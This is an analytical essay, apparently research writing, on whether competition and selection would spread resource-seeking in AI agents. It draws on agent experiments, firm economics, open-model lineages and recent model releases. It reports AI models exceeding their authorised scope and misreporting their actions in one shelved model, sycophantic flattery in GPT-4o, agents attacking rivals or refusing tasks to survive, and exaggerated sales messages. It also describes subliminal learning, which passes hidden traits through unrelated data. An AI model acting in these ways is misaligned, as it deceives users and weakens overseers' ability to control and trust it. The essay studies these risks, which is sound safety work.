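Here a simulated audience selected messages, and the models were then trained on the winners. This resembles breeding in which the breeders reward what pleases them without checking whether it is true, as Hendrycks feared. But there was only one pass of training, so deception could not build up over generations. Qwen's sales pitches also became more misleading while gaining almost no customers, so something besides the audience's preference may have contributed, such as the fine-tuning itself. Reasoning may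 also have contributed, because the models produced written reasoning before each message, and it could include the conclusion that exaggeration sells. Selection would then favour that reasoning along with the message.

### Cooperation across generations

Vallinder and Hughes (2024), in *Cultural Evolution of Cooperation among LLM Agents*, ran a longer experiment with models that are now well out of date. Twelve agents played a game in which one player can give units of a resource to another, who receives twice as many. Everyone does best if all give generously, but each player gains in the short run by keeping everything. Players could see how their partner had recently treated someone else. After 12 rounds, the richer half survived. Six new agents then read the survivors' strategies and wrote modified versions for themselves, and the game began again. The experiment ran for ten generations.

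The agents thus survived by gathering resources, but this did not always favour hoarding. Agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet became more generous in three of five runs, and everyone's wealth grew too. Agents based on GPT-4o became less generous, and those based on Gemini 1.5 Flash changed little overall. Initial generosity may have mattered, since the first generation gave away at least 50 per cent of its resources on average in the three Claude runs where generosity grew, compared with 44 and 47 per cent in the other two.

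When Vallinder and Hughes let players spend resources to reduce each other's, the Claude agents did better still, but the Gemini agents punished each other so often that they all became poorer. The same survival rule had different effects in different populations, so a premise about which traits competition rewards has to account for how the other agents respond.

It is hard to tell how much of the change in generosity was due to selection. The instructions told agents to maximise their resources and explained that the best half would survive, so an agent could adopt a good strategy by reasoning about the game. New Claude agents were often more generous than the survivors whose advice they had read, while new GPT-4o agents were often less generous. In the Price equation, that difference belongs to the transmission term rather than the selection term. Selection probably also increased generosity.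 In six generations of the most successful Claude run, the survivors were increasingly generous compared with the agents that dropped out. This happened in only two generations of the best GPT-4o run.

### Survival behaviour without selection

An agent might also try to survive even if none of its ancestors gained by doing so. In *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?*, Masumori and Ikegami (2025) placed agents on a grid where they could collect energy, share it, reproduce, or attack others and take their energy. Moving used energy, and an agent that ran out died. The researchers did not give the agents a goal of surviving, but did tell them that they could die and could "attack and kill" each other.

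In one test, two agents had little energy left and no source of more. Agents based on GPT-4o attacked in 83 per cent of trials, and those based on two Gemini models attacked in half of theirs. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4 never attacked, and Claude 3.5 Haiku usually shared its energy. The percentages are all multiples of one-sixth, so there may have been as few as six trials for each model. Adding the sentence "You are a player in a simulation game" cut GPT-4o's attack rate to 17 per cent.

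Masumori and Ikegami take this drop as a sign that the attacks reflected genuine survival instincts rather than play. But it could equally mean that the model was continuing the kind of story the wording suggested. They found similar behaviour in early trials with milder words than "kill", so that word alone doesn't explain the attacks.

In another test, the agents had to fetch treasure from beyond a poisonous area and learned that they would die soon after stepping into it. GPT-4o agents obeyed in every trial when the path was safe, but in only a third of trials when it was poisonous. GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro always went ahead. An agent that refused may have valued its life for its own sake, or it may have expected to die before it reached the treasure, in which case staying alive was the only way to have another chance at the task. Omohundro's example of a chess robot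 relies on the same reasoning.

Selection within the simulation can't explain these results. The two tests had no generations. Agents did reproduce in the longer simulations, but each population used one model with the same general instructions, so parents had little to pass on that would distinguish one family from another. Masumori and Ikegami's explanation is that human writing is full of reasoning about survival, which the models learned to imitate. If so, natural selection still contributed to the results, but by acting on the ancestors of the people who wrote the text.

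### Separating selection from reasoning

The same behaviour can therefore come from selection, from planning or from imitation. One clue is how an agent responds to a threat that is new to its lineage. Tierra's resistant programs did well against the parasites around them but had no defence ready for the kind that came next. An agent that reasons can react to a danger the first time it reads about it, as GPT-4o did at the edge of the poison. The experiments differ a good deal in how far they let us separate these causes:

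| Experiment | What brought success | Who set the standard | Could the agents' reasoning explain the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tierra | Quick copying, few errors, use of others' code and processor time | Nobody scored programs; Ray set the environment | No |
| Avida | Leaving working copies despite mutation | The environment, which people designed | No |
| Random code | Overwriting others with copies | Nobody scored programs; people chose the language | No |
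| Darwin Gödel Machine | Scores on programming tasks | Researchers | It explains the new variants, but not which ones became parents |
| Digital Red Queen | Outlasting and removing rivals | Researchers | No; a language model wrote the warriors, but they did not reason |
| Messages for an audience | Winning simulated votes, customers and attention | The simulated audience | Partly |
| Giving game | Being in the richer half | Researchers, who told the agents the rule | To a large extent |
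| Energy grid | Enough energy to live and reproduce, with little for agents to inherit | Researchers set the rules but no goal | Yes, as could imitation of human writing |

The strongest evidence for selection without planning comes from tiny programs that have little in common with today's AI agents. The experiments with language models are more realistic, but in most of them reasoning shapes either the agents' behaviour or the variants they produce. No experiment described here has language-model agents copying themselves for many generations with nobody scoring them, the case that worries both Boudry and Hendrycks.

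As a simple control, Vallinder and Hughes could repeat their game but draw the survivors by lot. New agents would still read the survivors' strategies and try to improve on them, so if generosity rose just as fast, selection would not be needed to explain it. El and Zou could likewise train a model on randomly chosen messages to see how much deception comes from fine-tuning alone. Resource-seeking could be tested the same way. If agents came to hoard computing power even when a lottery decided which of them left copies, the cause would have to be planning, imitation or biased inheritance. It would be good evidence for selection if hoarding spread only when hoarders left more copies, even if the agents could also explain why they hoarded.

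## What the record of firms shows

Firms have competed for much longer than AI agents, and economists have detailed records of which grew and which closed. Like the agents in the selection argument, firms can succeed without reasoning well. A shop may survive because its owner foresaw what customers would want, or because it happened to open on the right street. By the 1950s economists were already asking whether competition could substitute for planning by firms.

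### Survival without a plan

*Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* (Alchian, 1950) objected to the textbook idea that managers maximise profits. Every choice has a range of possible outcomes, so nobody can know beforehand which choice will earn the most. But economists can still predict what firms will be like, because the ones that lose money go out of business.

Alchian imagines thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they have picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations, so before long only the people on that road are still moving. Someone who knew where the stations were could have predicted this, though none of the travellers could. Similarly, suppose wages rise and every employer truthfully says this has not changed how many people they employ. Firms that already used fewer workers now have lower costs than their rivals and are more likely to survive, so the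 average firm will end up using less labour through this one-step sorting.

In 1953 Milton Friedman drew a stronger conclusion, that firms behave as if they were maximising their returns. He compared them to the leaves on a tree, which are densest where there is most sun, as if each leaf had worked out the best position. He argued that a business whose habits happen to be consistent with maximising returns prospers and can expand, whatever the reason for the habits. Other businesses lose money and need outside help to stay open.

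Alchian's claim is weaker and easier to defend. A firm survives by making some profit, which means doing better than its actual rivals, all of which may be quite bad. Selection can act only on what firms have tried. As Dutta and Radner's theorem showed, maximising the owners' profits can cause a firm to fail. *One analogy can hide another* (2009) observes that evolutionary economists and defenders of profit maximisation both count Alchian's article as support. The selection argument about AI needs only the weaker claim, since resource-seeking agents could become common by being slightly better than the alternatives.

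Alchian also warns against reading too much into survival. He borrows a thought experiment from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players are even again. About a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years, and if the players left the game to their heirs, perhaps a dozen would be playing after a thousand. So a firm's age is not evidence of any special quality unless we know how many firms started alongside it.

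### What firms inherit

Alchian treats imitation as the economic counterpart of heredity. Firms copy whatever successful firms seem to have in common, such as a usual mark-up or advertising policy, often without knowing whether it caused the success. Some copy badly and happen to find something better.

Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter developed this into a full theory in their 1982 book *An Evolutionary Theory of Economic Change*. They treat routines as what firms inherit. A routine is a regular way of doing something, such as setting prices, hiring staff or maintaining machines, and it can outlast the people who started it. Selection occurs as firms with profitable routines expand, so that more of the industry's work follows those routines. The theory also includes deliberate search, since firms with disappointing results look for better routines.

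Yudkowsky doubts that corporations pass on enough of their traits to evolve in this way, and some evidence supports him. *What Drives Differences in Management?* (Brynjolfsson, Foster and colleagues, 2017) surveyed management practices at 32,000 American manufacturing plants and found that 40 per cent of the variation was between plants belonging to the same firm. Some of those plants may need different management because they do different work, but the figure suggests that routines don't spread easily even within a firm.

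Copying can also be expensive. PEDL (2017), a research programme on firms in poorer countries, describes a randomised trial in which consultants taught manufacturers better management. The consulting cost about $250,000 per firm and raised a typical firm's profits by $325,000 in the first year, yet the firms had not adopted the new routines on their own.

### How far apart competitors remain

Competing firms differ widely in productivity. They would be about equally productive if markets quickly removed inefficient firms, or if those firms could easily copy better ones. *What Determines Productivity?* (Syverson 2010) compares plants in the same narrowly defined American manufacturing industries. In the average industry, a plant at the 90th percentile of productivity makes 1.92 times as much as a plant at the 10th percentile from the same measured inputs. In China and India, the average ratio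 is more than five.

These figures measure total factor productivity, which is a plant's output divided by a weighted combination of its labour, machinery and materials. The weights reflect how much output responds to each input, and economists often estimate them from each input's share of costs. A simpler measure is revenue per hour of work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *New Product Helps Us Understand Economic Performance By Industry* (2019) reports that in 2015 plants at the 75th percentile earned about 150 per cent more per hour than plants at the 25th. This gap is larger partly because revenue per hour leaves out machinery, so a highly automated plant looks productive even if its machines were expensive.

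A plant's productivity lead also lasts for a while. By the estimates Syverson cites, a plant that is 10 per cent ahead of its industry this year will on average be 6 to 8 per cent ahead next year. At that rate, the lead would shrink to about 1 to 3 per cent after five years. Measurement errors probably make leads look shorter-lived than they are, but selection on productivity still seems to act on a trait that fades.

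More productive plants are more likely to survive in almost every country, period and industry that economists have examined. So selection occurs, but many firms that are far less productive than the best stay in business. That fits Alchian's account better than a literal reading of Friedman's.

### Efficient or merely profitable

Most of these studies measure output by revenue, because few plants report how many units they make. Revenue depends on price as well as efficiency. Suppose two bakeries use the same inputs. The first bakes 100 loaves an hour and sells them at £1 each. The second bakes only 80 but has no competitor nearby, so it can charge £1.50. The second takes £120 an hour and the first takes £100, so the less efficient bakery looks more productive. If costs at both rose to £110 an hour, the more efficient bakery would close.

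Foster, Haltiwanger and Syverson (2008), in *Reallocation, Firm Turnover, and Efficiency*, separated efficiency from profitability by studying industries where they could observe both quantities and prices. Efficient producers tended to charge less, so earlier studies based on revenue had understated the effect of efficiency on survival. Demand also affected survival, independently of efficiency. Markets therefore select for profitability, which can come from efficiency but also from a popular product or a location that leaves customers few alternatives.

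### How much selection changes an industry

An industry becomes more productive if its firms improve, or if its better firms grow at the expense of the rest. Dosi, Moschella and colleagues (2015), in *Productivity, market selection and corporate growth*, measured both in 36,144 manufacturing firms in France, Germany, Britain and the United States, mostly from 2000 to 2007. Let $s_i$ be firm $i$'s share of the industry's employees and $\pi_i$ its value added per employee (its sales minus the cost of inputs other than labour, divided by its number of workers). The change in the industry's productivity from one year to the next is

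$$\Delta\Pi = \sum_i \bar s_i\,\Delta\pi_i + \sum_i \bar\pi_i\,\Delta s_i,$$

where a bar marks a firm's average over the two years. This is the Price equation in a slightly different form. The sum on the right is the part due to selection, and the sum on the left is the part due to change within each firm.

Suppose two firms each employ half the workers in an industry. One raises its output per worker from 100 to 104 and the other from 60 to 62, while the more productive firm's share of workers grows from 50 to 51 per cent. The industry's average output per worker rises by 3.42, from 80 to 83.42. Improvement inside the firms accounts for 3.01 of the increase, and the shift of workers to the more productive firm accounts for 0.41, or about 12 per cent.

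Dosi and colleagues found that the real figures were mostly even lower. They also estimated the share of the variation in firms' sales growth that productivity could explain.

| Country | Share of productivity growth due to shifts between firms | Share of variation in sales growth that productivity explains |
|---|---|---|
| France | 10% | 19% |
| Germany | −1% | 18% |
| Britain | 6% | 14% |
| United States | 9% | 15% |

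These figures are medians, and the results varied a good deal by industry. In textiles, shifts between firms accounted for 57 per cent of productivity growth in France, but in the other three countries they reduced it. Selection was no stronger in Britain and the United States, although people usually think of their markets as more competitive.

Firms' growth was correlated mainly with changes in their productivity, rather than its level. A firm that became 10 per cent more productive grew about two percentage points faster that year, while a firm that was already 10 per cent ahead and kept that lead grew hardly any faster than its rivals. So a lasting lead in productivity did not compound, unlike the resource-seekers' advantage in the example of a hundred AI agents.

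The method probably misses some selection, because it leaves out firms that opened or closed and firms with fewer than 20 workers. An efficient firm that won customers while cutting staff would count as shrinking in the first column of the table, though not in the second. Dosi and colleagues also found stronger selection among small and medium-sized firms. Syverson's survey cites work in which business moving to better producers, including new ones, contributes substantially to productivity growth.

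Selection doesn't look overwhelming in data on firm births and deaths either. Dosi, Pugliese and Santoleri (2017), in *Growth and survival of the 'fitter'?*, followed new American firms and found that more productive ones were more likely to survive, but that productivity and profitability together explained only a modest part of the variation in closures. Profitability had no significant effect on survival. This seems to conflict with the finding that markets select for profitability, but new firms often lose money for years while investors wait for later profits, so their current profits may be a poor guide to their prospects.

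*Corporate performances and market selection* (Bottazzi, Secchi and colleagues, 2010) found that efficient French and Italian firms stayed more profitable than others, but that neither productivity nor profitability was strongly related to growth. Many successful firms apparently don't use their profits to expand, although Friedman's argument assumes that they do. Their owners may prefer dividends, or their managers may be happy with the firm's size.

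### Competition and bad management

Bloom and Van Reenen (2007) looked at routines more directly in *Measuring and Explaining Management Practices Across Firms and Countries*. They interviewed managers at 732 medium-sized firms in the same four countries and scored their answers about practices such as setting targets and dealing with poor performance. Firms with higher scores were more productive, more profitable and more likely to survive. Very bad management was more common where competition was weak and in family firms that passed control to the eldest son.

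Competition could produce this pattern by closing badly run firms or by frightening their managers into improving, and PEDL mentions both effects. Only the first is selection, since the second relies on managers foreseeing what will happen to them if they do nothing. Dosi and colleagues' results suggest that improvement inside firms usually contributes more, though some of it may come from luck or general technical progress rather than foresight.

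Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimate that management accounts for only about a fifth of the spread in productivity among American plants, roughly as much as research and development does.

The record of firms therefore gives the selection argument limited support. Organisations can prosper for reasons nobody in them understands, but most of the change in whole industries happens inside firms that people are trying to improve. None of these studies measured resource-seeking, so they don't show whether firms that gather more resources than they need last longer.

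### Why safety paid in aviation

Hendrycks expects competition to make companies give AI systems more autonomy and weaker moral constraints, because cautious companies will fall behind. Boudry and Friederich reply that flying became much safer while airlines competed for passengers. Hendrycks accepts that competition can improve safety, so they disagree about what made flying safer and whether the same conditions hold for AI.

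In aviation the buyers are usually passengers, so they have an obvious interest in safety. Crashes are public, and investigators can usually establish the cause. Airlines that neglect safety can lose customers and face huge claims. The 1988 bombing of a Pan Am flight over Lockerbie exposed serious failures in the airline's security, and the legal settlements contributed to its bankruptcy. Regulators also impose common standards, so a careful airline needn't worry that a rival will undercut it by skipping inspections. Boudry and Friederich attribute some of aviation's safety to better physics and engineering, which selection among airlines doesn't explain.

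They also point to nuclear power. The estimated frequency of damage to reactor cores fell over the decades, although some early critics had predicted that companies would compete to build cheap reactors and let standards slip. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths per unit of energy, even counting its accidents.

Nuclear power is weaker evidence about competition than aviation is. Customers have no reason to prefer electricity from a safe reactor, because it is the same as electricity from a dangerous one. Many reactors have belonged to state companies or regulated monopolies with few rivals. In the United States, the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 also caps what operators must pay after an accident. Most of the pressure to operate safely came from regulators, who could refuse a licence. The nuclear record shows that governments can make a dangerous industry safe, but not that markets do so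 by themselves.

Boudry and Friederich don't claim that they do, since they count on regulators and courts as well as customers to reward safety.

### Harm to people who are not customers

Safety is harder to sell when a product harms people other than its buyers. Boudry and Friederich's own example is nuclear power, which is among the safest and cleanest sources of energy but did not drive its more polluting competitors out of the market. A coal plant's smoke harms everyone downwind, and the price of its electricity won't reflect that damage unless the plant has to pay for it. Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests worked for the same reason, because drivers got the performance they had paid for and the extra pollution mostly affected other people.

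Whether a safety measure saves a firm money depends on how much of a disaster's cost the firm bears. Suppose a measure costs £2 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a disaster from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. A disaster would cost the firm £100 million and other people £400 million. The measure prevents £5 million of expected harm a year but reduces the firm's own expected losses by only £1 million, so careful firms have higher costs than careless ones. The measure would save the firm money if courts or regulators made the firm bear more than £200 million of the £500 million.

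Even then, selection would be slow, because disasters are rare. About 82 per cent of the careless firms would get through ten years without one, compared with 90 per cent of the careful firms. Inspections and insurance can speed this up by making carelessness expensive before anything goes wrong. They work less well if the possible damage exceeds the firm's value. A company with £300 million in assets can't pay for a £50 billion catastrophe, and fear of bankruptcy gives it no more reason to avoid one than to avoid a £300 million loss.

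Boudry and Friederich accept that AI is harder to regulate than aircraft and nuclear reactors, for two reasons. Nuclear regulators can concentrate on known ways for a reactor to fail, such as losing its coolant, but a general-purpose AI system could cause harm in countless ways. Its developers also understand much less about how it works. Boudry and Friederich deny that either difference would favour selfish systems. They argue that a widely used system will face many kinds of test, each designed by people with some foresight.

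This reply works best for harm to customers. Buyers, like the owner of the trading agent in the discussion of breeding, have little reason to test for harm to outsiders, however many other tests they run. Market selection is therefore least likely to remove the resource-seeking that harms outsiders, unless the law makes somebody responsible for it.

### Firms whose routines are software

In a firm run largely by AI, many routines would be files, including the models, their instructions and their records of past work. The firm could set up a new branch by copying those files instead of sending experienced staff to train new employees. Suppose that each branch trained by staff keeps 90 per cent of the lead the previous branch had over its rivals. After ten steps, about 35 per cent of the original lead would be left. Exact copies would still follow the original routines after any number of steps,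 so Yudkowsky's objection that corporations pass on too little would be much weaker.

But a routine's results also depend on where a firm uses it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues link differences in management to the local business environment and workers' education, among other things. Copying a shipping company's software would not reproduce its port berths or its customers' trust. New branches would still need buyers, buildings and permits, which take time to get. AI-run firms might therefore grow much more slowly than their software can copy itself, and the link between productivity and growth could stay weak.

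The link between profit and growth is weak partly because owners and managers of ordinary firms often choose not to turn profits into growth. This reason might disappear with AI managers, which could have instructions to reinvest every pound and would not get tired of expanding. Firms with such managers could gradually outgrow those that paid dividends.

Easy copying could also weaken selection between firms. If a supplier sold the same AI manager to every company in an industry, the companies would improve together and none would gain on the others. Dosi and colleagues' method would count this as change inside firms. There would still be selection among the AI managers, since some would win more contracts than others. It would favour whatever traits led companies to buy and keep them, including being hard to remove.

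Wholesale copying may spread habits that contributed nothing to a firm's success. A company that installs a rival's software gets all of it, not just the few practices a human imitator would usually pick out. If the most profitable AI manager also happened to claim more computing power than it needed, that habit would spread along with the skills that made it profitable. The imperfect imitators Alchian described might have lost the habit by accident, but exact copies would keep it until somebody noticed and removed it.

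Identical copies have a safety advantage because engineers who find a fault in one can fix it in all of them. Airlines already benefit from this when engineers correct a fault in every aircraft of a type after a crash, and a software company could fix every copy of an AI manager within hours. Until somebody finds the fault, however, every copy has it. Passengers can leave a careless airline for a more careful one after a crash. But if every firm in an industry uses the same AI manager and it fails everywhere on the same day, customers have no safer rival to turn to, so competition cannot select against the flaw.

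## Variation, heredity and selection in AI systems now in use

The selection argument requires variation, heredity and differences in fitness within the same population, so anyone applying it to real AI systems must first decide what that population consists of.

Boudry and Friederich, summarising Hendrycks, find variation among models such as GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Gemini, heredity in the line from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, and selection in the market, where companies with the best AI win. But this switches populations partway through the argument, from the models that vary to the companies that compete. A company might win because it has cheap electricity or a large sales force, and its models would then spread regardless of their traits.

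### What the population consists of

At least five kinds of thing could make up the population:

| Unit | How it spreads | What usually ends it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights, the numbers that make up a trained model | Someone copies a file exactly | The owner withdraws it or people stop running it |
| Fine-tunes | A developer trains an existing model further | A newer base model makes it out of date |
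| Prompts and memories | People or agents copy and edit text | Someone rewrites or deletes the text |
| Agent products, which combine models, prompts and tools | A company sells more of them, and rivals imitate them | Customers leave or the company closes the product |
| Companies | Others copy their methods or hire their staff | Bankruptcy or a takeover |

A trait can also belong to one unit and not another. If an agent's habit of requesting extra computing power comes from its prompt, the habit will survive a change of model, as the Darwin Gödel Machine's improvements did. If the habit comes from the weights, rewriting the prompt may not remove it.

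Even within one kind of unit, which one is fittest depends on how we measure fitness. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, studied Hugging Face, the main website where developers share open models. FLUX.1-dev, an image generator, had the most direct derivatives, but the most downloaded model was one that detects explicit images. FLUX.1-dev is fitter if we count derivatives, while the detector is probably fitter if we count copies in use.

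### Drexler's objection

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his work on nanotechnology, doubts that whole AI systems face the kind of selection that shaped animals. In *The Resource Frame* (revised January 2026), he argues that selection in machine learning acts on parts and methods. Training keeps the weights that reduce a model's errors. Researchers keep the network designs that learn efficiently, the training procedures that reliably produce useful systems, and the data that lead to the behaviour they want. None of these choices favours a system for staying in existence.

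An animal that fails to keep itself alive passes nothing on, so all its other abilities evolved in the service of survival and reproduction. AI systems don't have to work this way, because people can build, copy and update them, and start them when there is a task to do. A single application may briefly use dozens of models without involving any lasting individual. Failures are useful too, because training uses a model's errors to improve it. A published paper can also spread a good idea to unrelated systems, whereas bats cannot inherit the wings that evolved in birds.

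Drexler accepts that AI systems undergo real selection, but he thinks it favours being useful and pleasing to people, much as animal breeding does. He worries that AI systems might become extremely good at giving people what they appear to want, and weaken people's judgement and independence in the process. His example is social media algorithms that companies optimised for engagement. Like Masumori and Ikegami, he thinks language models can pick up survival-seeking behaviour from human writing, but he expects such behaviour to depend on context and to be easier to change than a basic drive.

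This is a good objection to the idea that ordinary training will give AI systems an animal's drive to survive, but a weaker one to the selection argument, which doesn't require such a drive. Even if training selects only for performance, people can still keep some whole systems longer than others, and later systems can resemble the ones people kept.

Drexler also argues that the burden of proof is uneven, because someone who thinks dangerous autonomy is inevitable has to show that every sufficiently capable AI will develop it, while he only has to show that some designs remain steerable. That seems right as a reply to a claim of inevitability, but the selection argument is about which designs become common. A steerable design could still lose to a less steerable one that did more work for the same price. Drexler allows for something like this in a footnote that lists profit maximisation by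 AI or corporate entities among the ways goal-directed systems could arise.

### Two million open models

Open models offer an unusually good record of descent, because many developers publish their models and name the ones they started from. Laufer and colleagues collected the records of 1.86 million models on Hugging Face and used them to draw family trees. One tree starts with IBM's Granite 3.1, which had 146 recorded descendants over five generations. Of its eighteen direct offspring, five were fine-tunes and thirteen were quantisations, compressed versions that need less memory. Only two of the eighteen, both fine-tunes, had offspring of their own.

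Models differ greatly in how many descendants they have. Some lineages go back nearly 40 generations, but many families are shallow, with one popular model and a large number of direct derivatives.

To measure heredity, Laufer and colleagues compared models by the labels in their public records, such as licence, languages and task. Models from the same family were much more alike than models picked at random. Two fine-tunes of the same parent were, on average, more alike than either was to the parent. Random copying errors would make them less alike, since each would differ from the parent in its own way.

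The result makes sense if developers tend to make the same changes. Suppose 60 per cent of the people who fine-tune a model replace its label with the same new one, and the rest keep the original. A child then matches its parent 40 per cent of the time, but two siblings match 52 per cent of the time, because they match when both labels changed (36 per cent) and when neither did (16 per cent). If everyone who changed the label had chosen a different new one, siblings would match only 16 per cent of the time.

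Some of the similarity between siblings may come from how models are labeled, since fine-tunes of the same parent can all include its name in their labels, while the parent's own labels would not. But Laufer and colleagues found broadly similar patterns when they compared the models' written descriptions.

They also followed particular traits from parent to child:

- Licences changed in 15 per cent of about 320,000 cases, usually from restrictive or commercial licences to more permissive ones.
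- The model's main task changed in 23 per cent of cases, and 95 per cent of those changes fitted a single ordering of tasks.
- Models that supported many languages tended to have offspring that listed only English.
- Descriptions became shorter. A parent's was about twice as long as its child's, and about 30 per cent of derivative models had descriptions that mentioned automatic generation.

Laufer and colleagues suggest that these trends reflect environmental pressures, such as demand for English-language products. But in the Price equation, a change between parent and child belongs to the transmission term, not the selection term. If developers make English-only fine-tunes because customers want English, English can spread even if English-only models leave no more offspring than others. Detecting selection would require comparing how many offspring each kind of model leaves, which this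 analysis does not do.

The study is therefore strong evidence of descent with modification but weak evidence of selection. It also suggests that the "developmental bias" in Godfrey-Smith's stricter conditions is large among open models. Resource-seeking could spread without any selection if developers all pushed their fine-tunes towards it.

The rates of change give a rough estimate of how strong selection would have to be. To avoid dying out, a habit would need a fitness advantage of about 18 per cent if fine-tuning removed it as often as it changes licences, and about 30 per cent if fine-tuning removed it as often as it changes tasks. Both advantages are large. But labels are a poor guide to behaviour, because a developer can change a licence by editing one line of text, without changing the weights. A habit of hoarding compute might survive dozens of fine-tunes or disappear after the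 first.

A trait can also be common because of a founder effect, in which a population has a trait mainly because its few founders happened to have it. *Founder effects shape the evolutionary dynamics of multimodality in open LLM families* (2026) uses the same collection of models, with about three million recorded links between parents and children, to study how models that handle both images and text spread. If the developer of a very popular base model accidentally gave it a tendency to hoard compute, thousands of derivatives might inherit the tendency. Someone who counted them could easily mistake the popularity of the base model for an advantage of hoarding.

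### Traits hidden in unrelated data

Behaviour can pass between models without any label to record it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a teacher language model a trait, had it generate data with no apparent connection to that trait, and then fine-tuned a student model on the data.

*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes a typical case. A teacher model is given a prompt saying that it is obsessed with cats, and then continues sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". A student model trained on these numbers sometimes becomes fond of cats too, and may answer questions with cat puns, though there are no references to cats in its training data. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, and also showed it in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Other researchers later found it in one of Google's Gemma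 models.

This matters for heredity because developers often train models on text written by other models. They can delete text that expresses an unwanted trait, but they can't find the trait by reading number sequences that show no sign of it. If models could pass on resource-seeking this way, the trait could survive filtering of the training data.

Subliminal learning is limited mainly by the fact that teacher and student generally have to start from the same base model. A company that uses one of its models to train another with the same base could pass on hidden traits, but a rival with a different base model would probably get only what the text visibly contains. So subliminal learning would make models within a family more alike but would do little to spread traits between families.

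This kind of inheritance may have another limit. The title of the 2026 paper calls subliminal learning an artifact of LoRA, a fine-tuning method that reduces computation by leaving the original weights alone and training a small set of additional numbers. If that is right, developers might block the inheritance by fine-tuning differently. The paper concentrates on open models because OpenAI doesn't publish the details of the fine-tuning it offers customers, so it is harder to say what causes the effect in the GPT models.

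The experiments show that a preference, such as a fondness for cats, can pass through unrelated data, but they don't show how faithfully a much more complicated pattern of behaviour, such as a habit of acquiring servers, would do so, or for how many generations.

### What users favoured in GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then one of the main models in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

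Users' feedback had helped produce this behaviour. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), a copy of OpenAI's first statement on its community forum, explains that the company shapes its models using signals such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that it gave too much weight to short-term feedback in this update. Users rewarded what pleased them at the time, much as the simulated audience did in El and Zou's experiment.

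Strictly speaking, the ratings were part of training. Selection came three days later, when OpenAI chose to keep the older of two versions of GPT-4o. Training had pushed the model towards flattery, and OpenAI's choice removed the more flattering version. OpenAI could do this quickly because the change was so obvious, and it might have kept a model that was only slightly more flattering.

OpenAI responded by changing how it uses feedback, to give much more weight to long-term satisfaction. Suppose that 12 per cent of users give a flattering model a thumbs-up and 10 per cent give one to a plainer model, but the flattering model loses 3 per cent of its users each month and the plainer one loses 2 per cent. A company choosing by ratings would keep the flattering model, while one choosing by how many users remained after a year would keep the plainer model, which would have 78 per cent of its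 users left compared with 69 per cent. But if flattery also made people stay longer, as Drexler fears, the flattering model would win on both measures.

GPT-4o's later history suggests that users can become attached to a model. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Many users protested, and within days OpenAI restored the model for paying subscribers. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

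OpenAI kept GPT-4o available about six months longer than planned because removing it upset people. Like the invoice program, it did not have to try to survive. Its warmth and familiarity seem to have helped, though users had various reasons for wanting it back, and some may simply have built their routines around it. This is closer to influence than to resource-seeking in the ordinary sense. OpenAI had named emotional over-reliance as one of the risks of the April update, and such reliance also makes a model hard to switch off.

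Boudry claims, quoting Drexler in support, that a released model has no stake in deceiving anyone. Both episodes bear on this claim. GPT-4o's behaviour towards users affected how long each version lasted, so released models are under some selection. But this doesn't show that deception helps a model last, since the version withdrawn in April was the one that told people what they wanted to hear.

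The reprieve was also temporary. Attachment would spread through selection only if models that people become attached to left more descendants, or lasted long enough to make up a larger share of the models in use. A six-month delay for one model is weak evidence of either.

### What OpenAI held back

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal, reports that researchers had raised safety concerns during internal testing. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, one on staying within the scope users had authorised and the other on reporting the actions it had taken during a task.

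This case is closer to the selection argument than GPT-4o's flattery is. An agent that exceeds its authorised scope may gain access it doesn't need, which would count as resource-seeking, and an agent that misreports its actions makes this harder to notice. The tests also found that two successive models differed in this respect. Hendrycks's evidence of variety among AI agents did not show whether they vary in anything like resource-seeking, but these two models apparently did.

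OpenAI selected against the trait, but this involved a trade-off. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had become more persistent in completing tasks, but that OpenAI had to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. Customers value persistence because they don't want an agent that gives up at the first error message. But a persistent agent may also try things that nobody allowed. If the two traits usually come together, competition to sell persistent agents will favour unauthorised behaviour as a side effect, and developers will have to keep removing it.

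Boudry and Friederich expect this sort of intervention from human breeders, and Hendrycks expects competition to make it rarer. One case can't settle the matter. OpenAI gave up a release, at least for a time, despite strong rivals. But Beaumont also describes an industry-wide push to slow down and new pressure on companies to answer for their models, with AI executives due to meet President Trump the next day. OpenAI might have decided differently under less pressure. The known cases may also overstate how often companies intervene, because a model that a company quietly approves despite poor results attracts less attention than one it publicly holds back.

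The accounts differ on whether OpenAI delayed the model or scrapped it, which matters for heredity. If a developer scraps a model and starts again from an earlier one, the unwanted trait may be lost. If the developer retrains the same model until it passes testing, the trait may disappear or may only become harder to detect. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, so shelving one version did not end the lineage.

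OpenAI has made such tests a regular part of development. Its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra describes an alignment evaluation that can block a model even from internal use, along with monitoring of everything OpenAI's agents do, including their written reasoning. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) sets out further stages, from sandboxes during research to safeguards after release.

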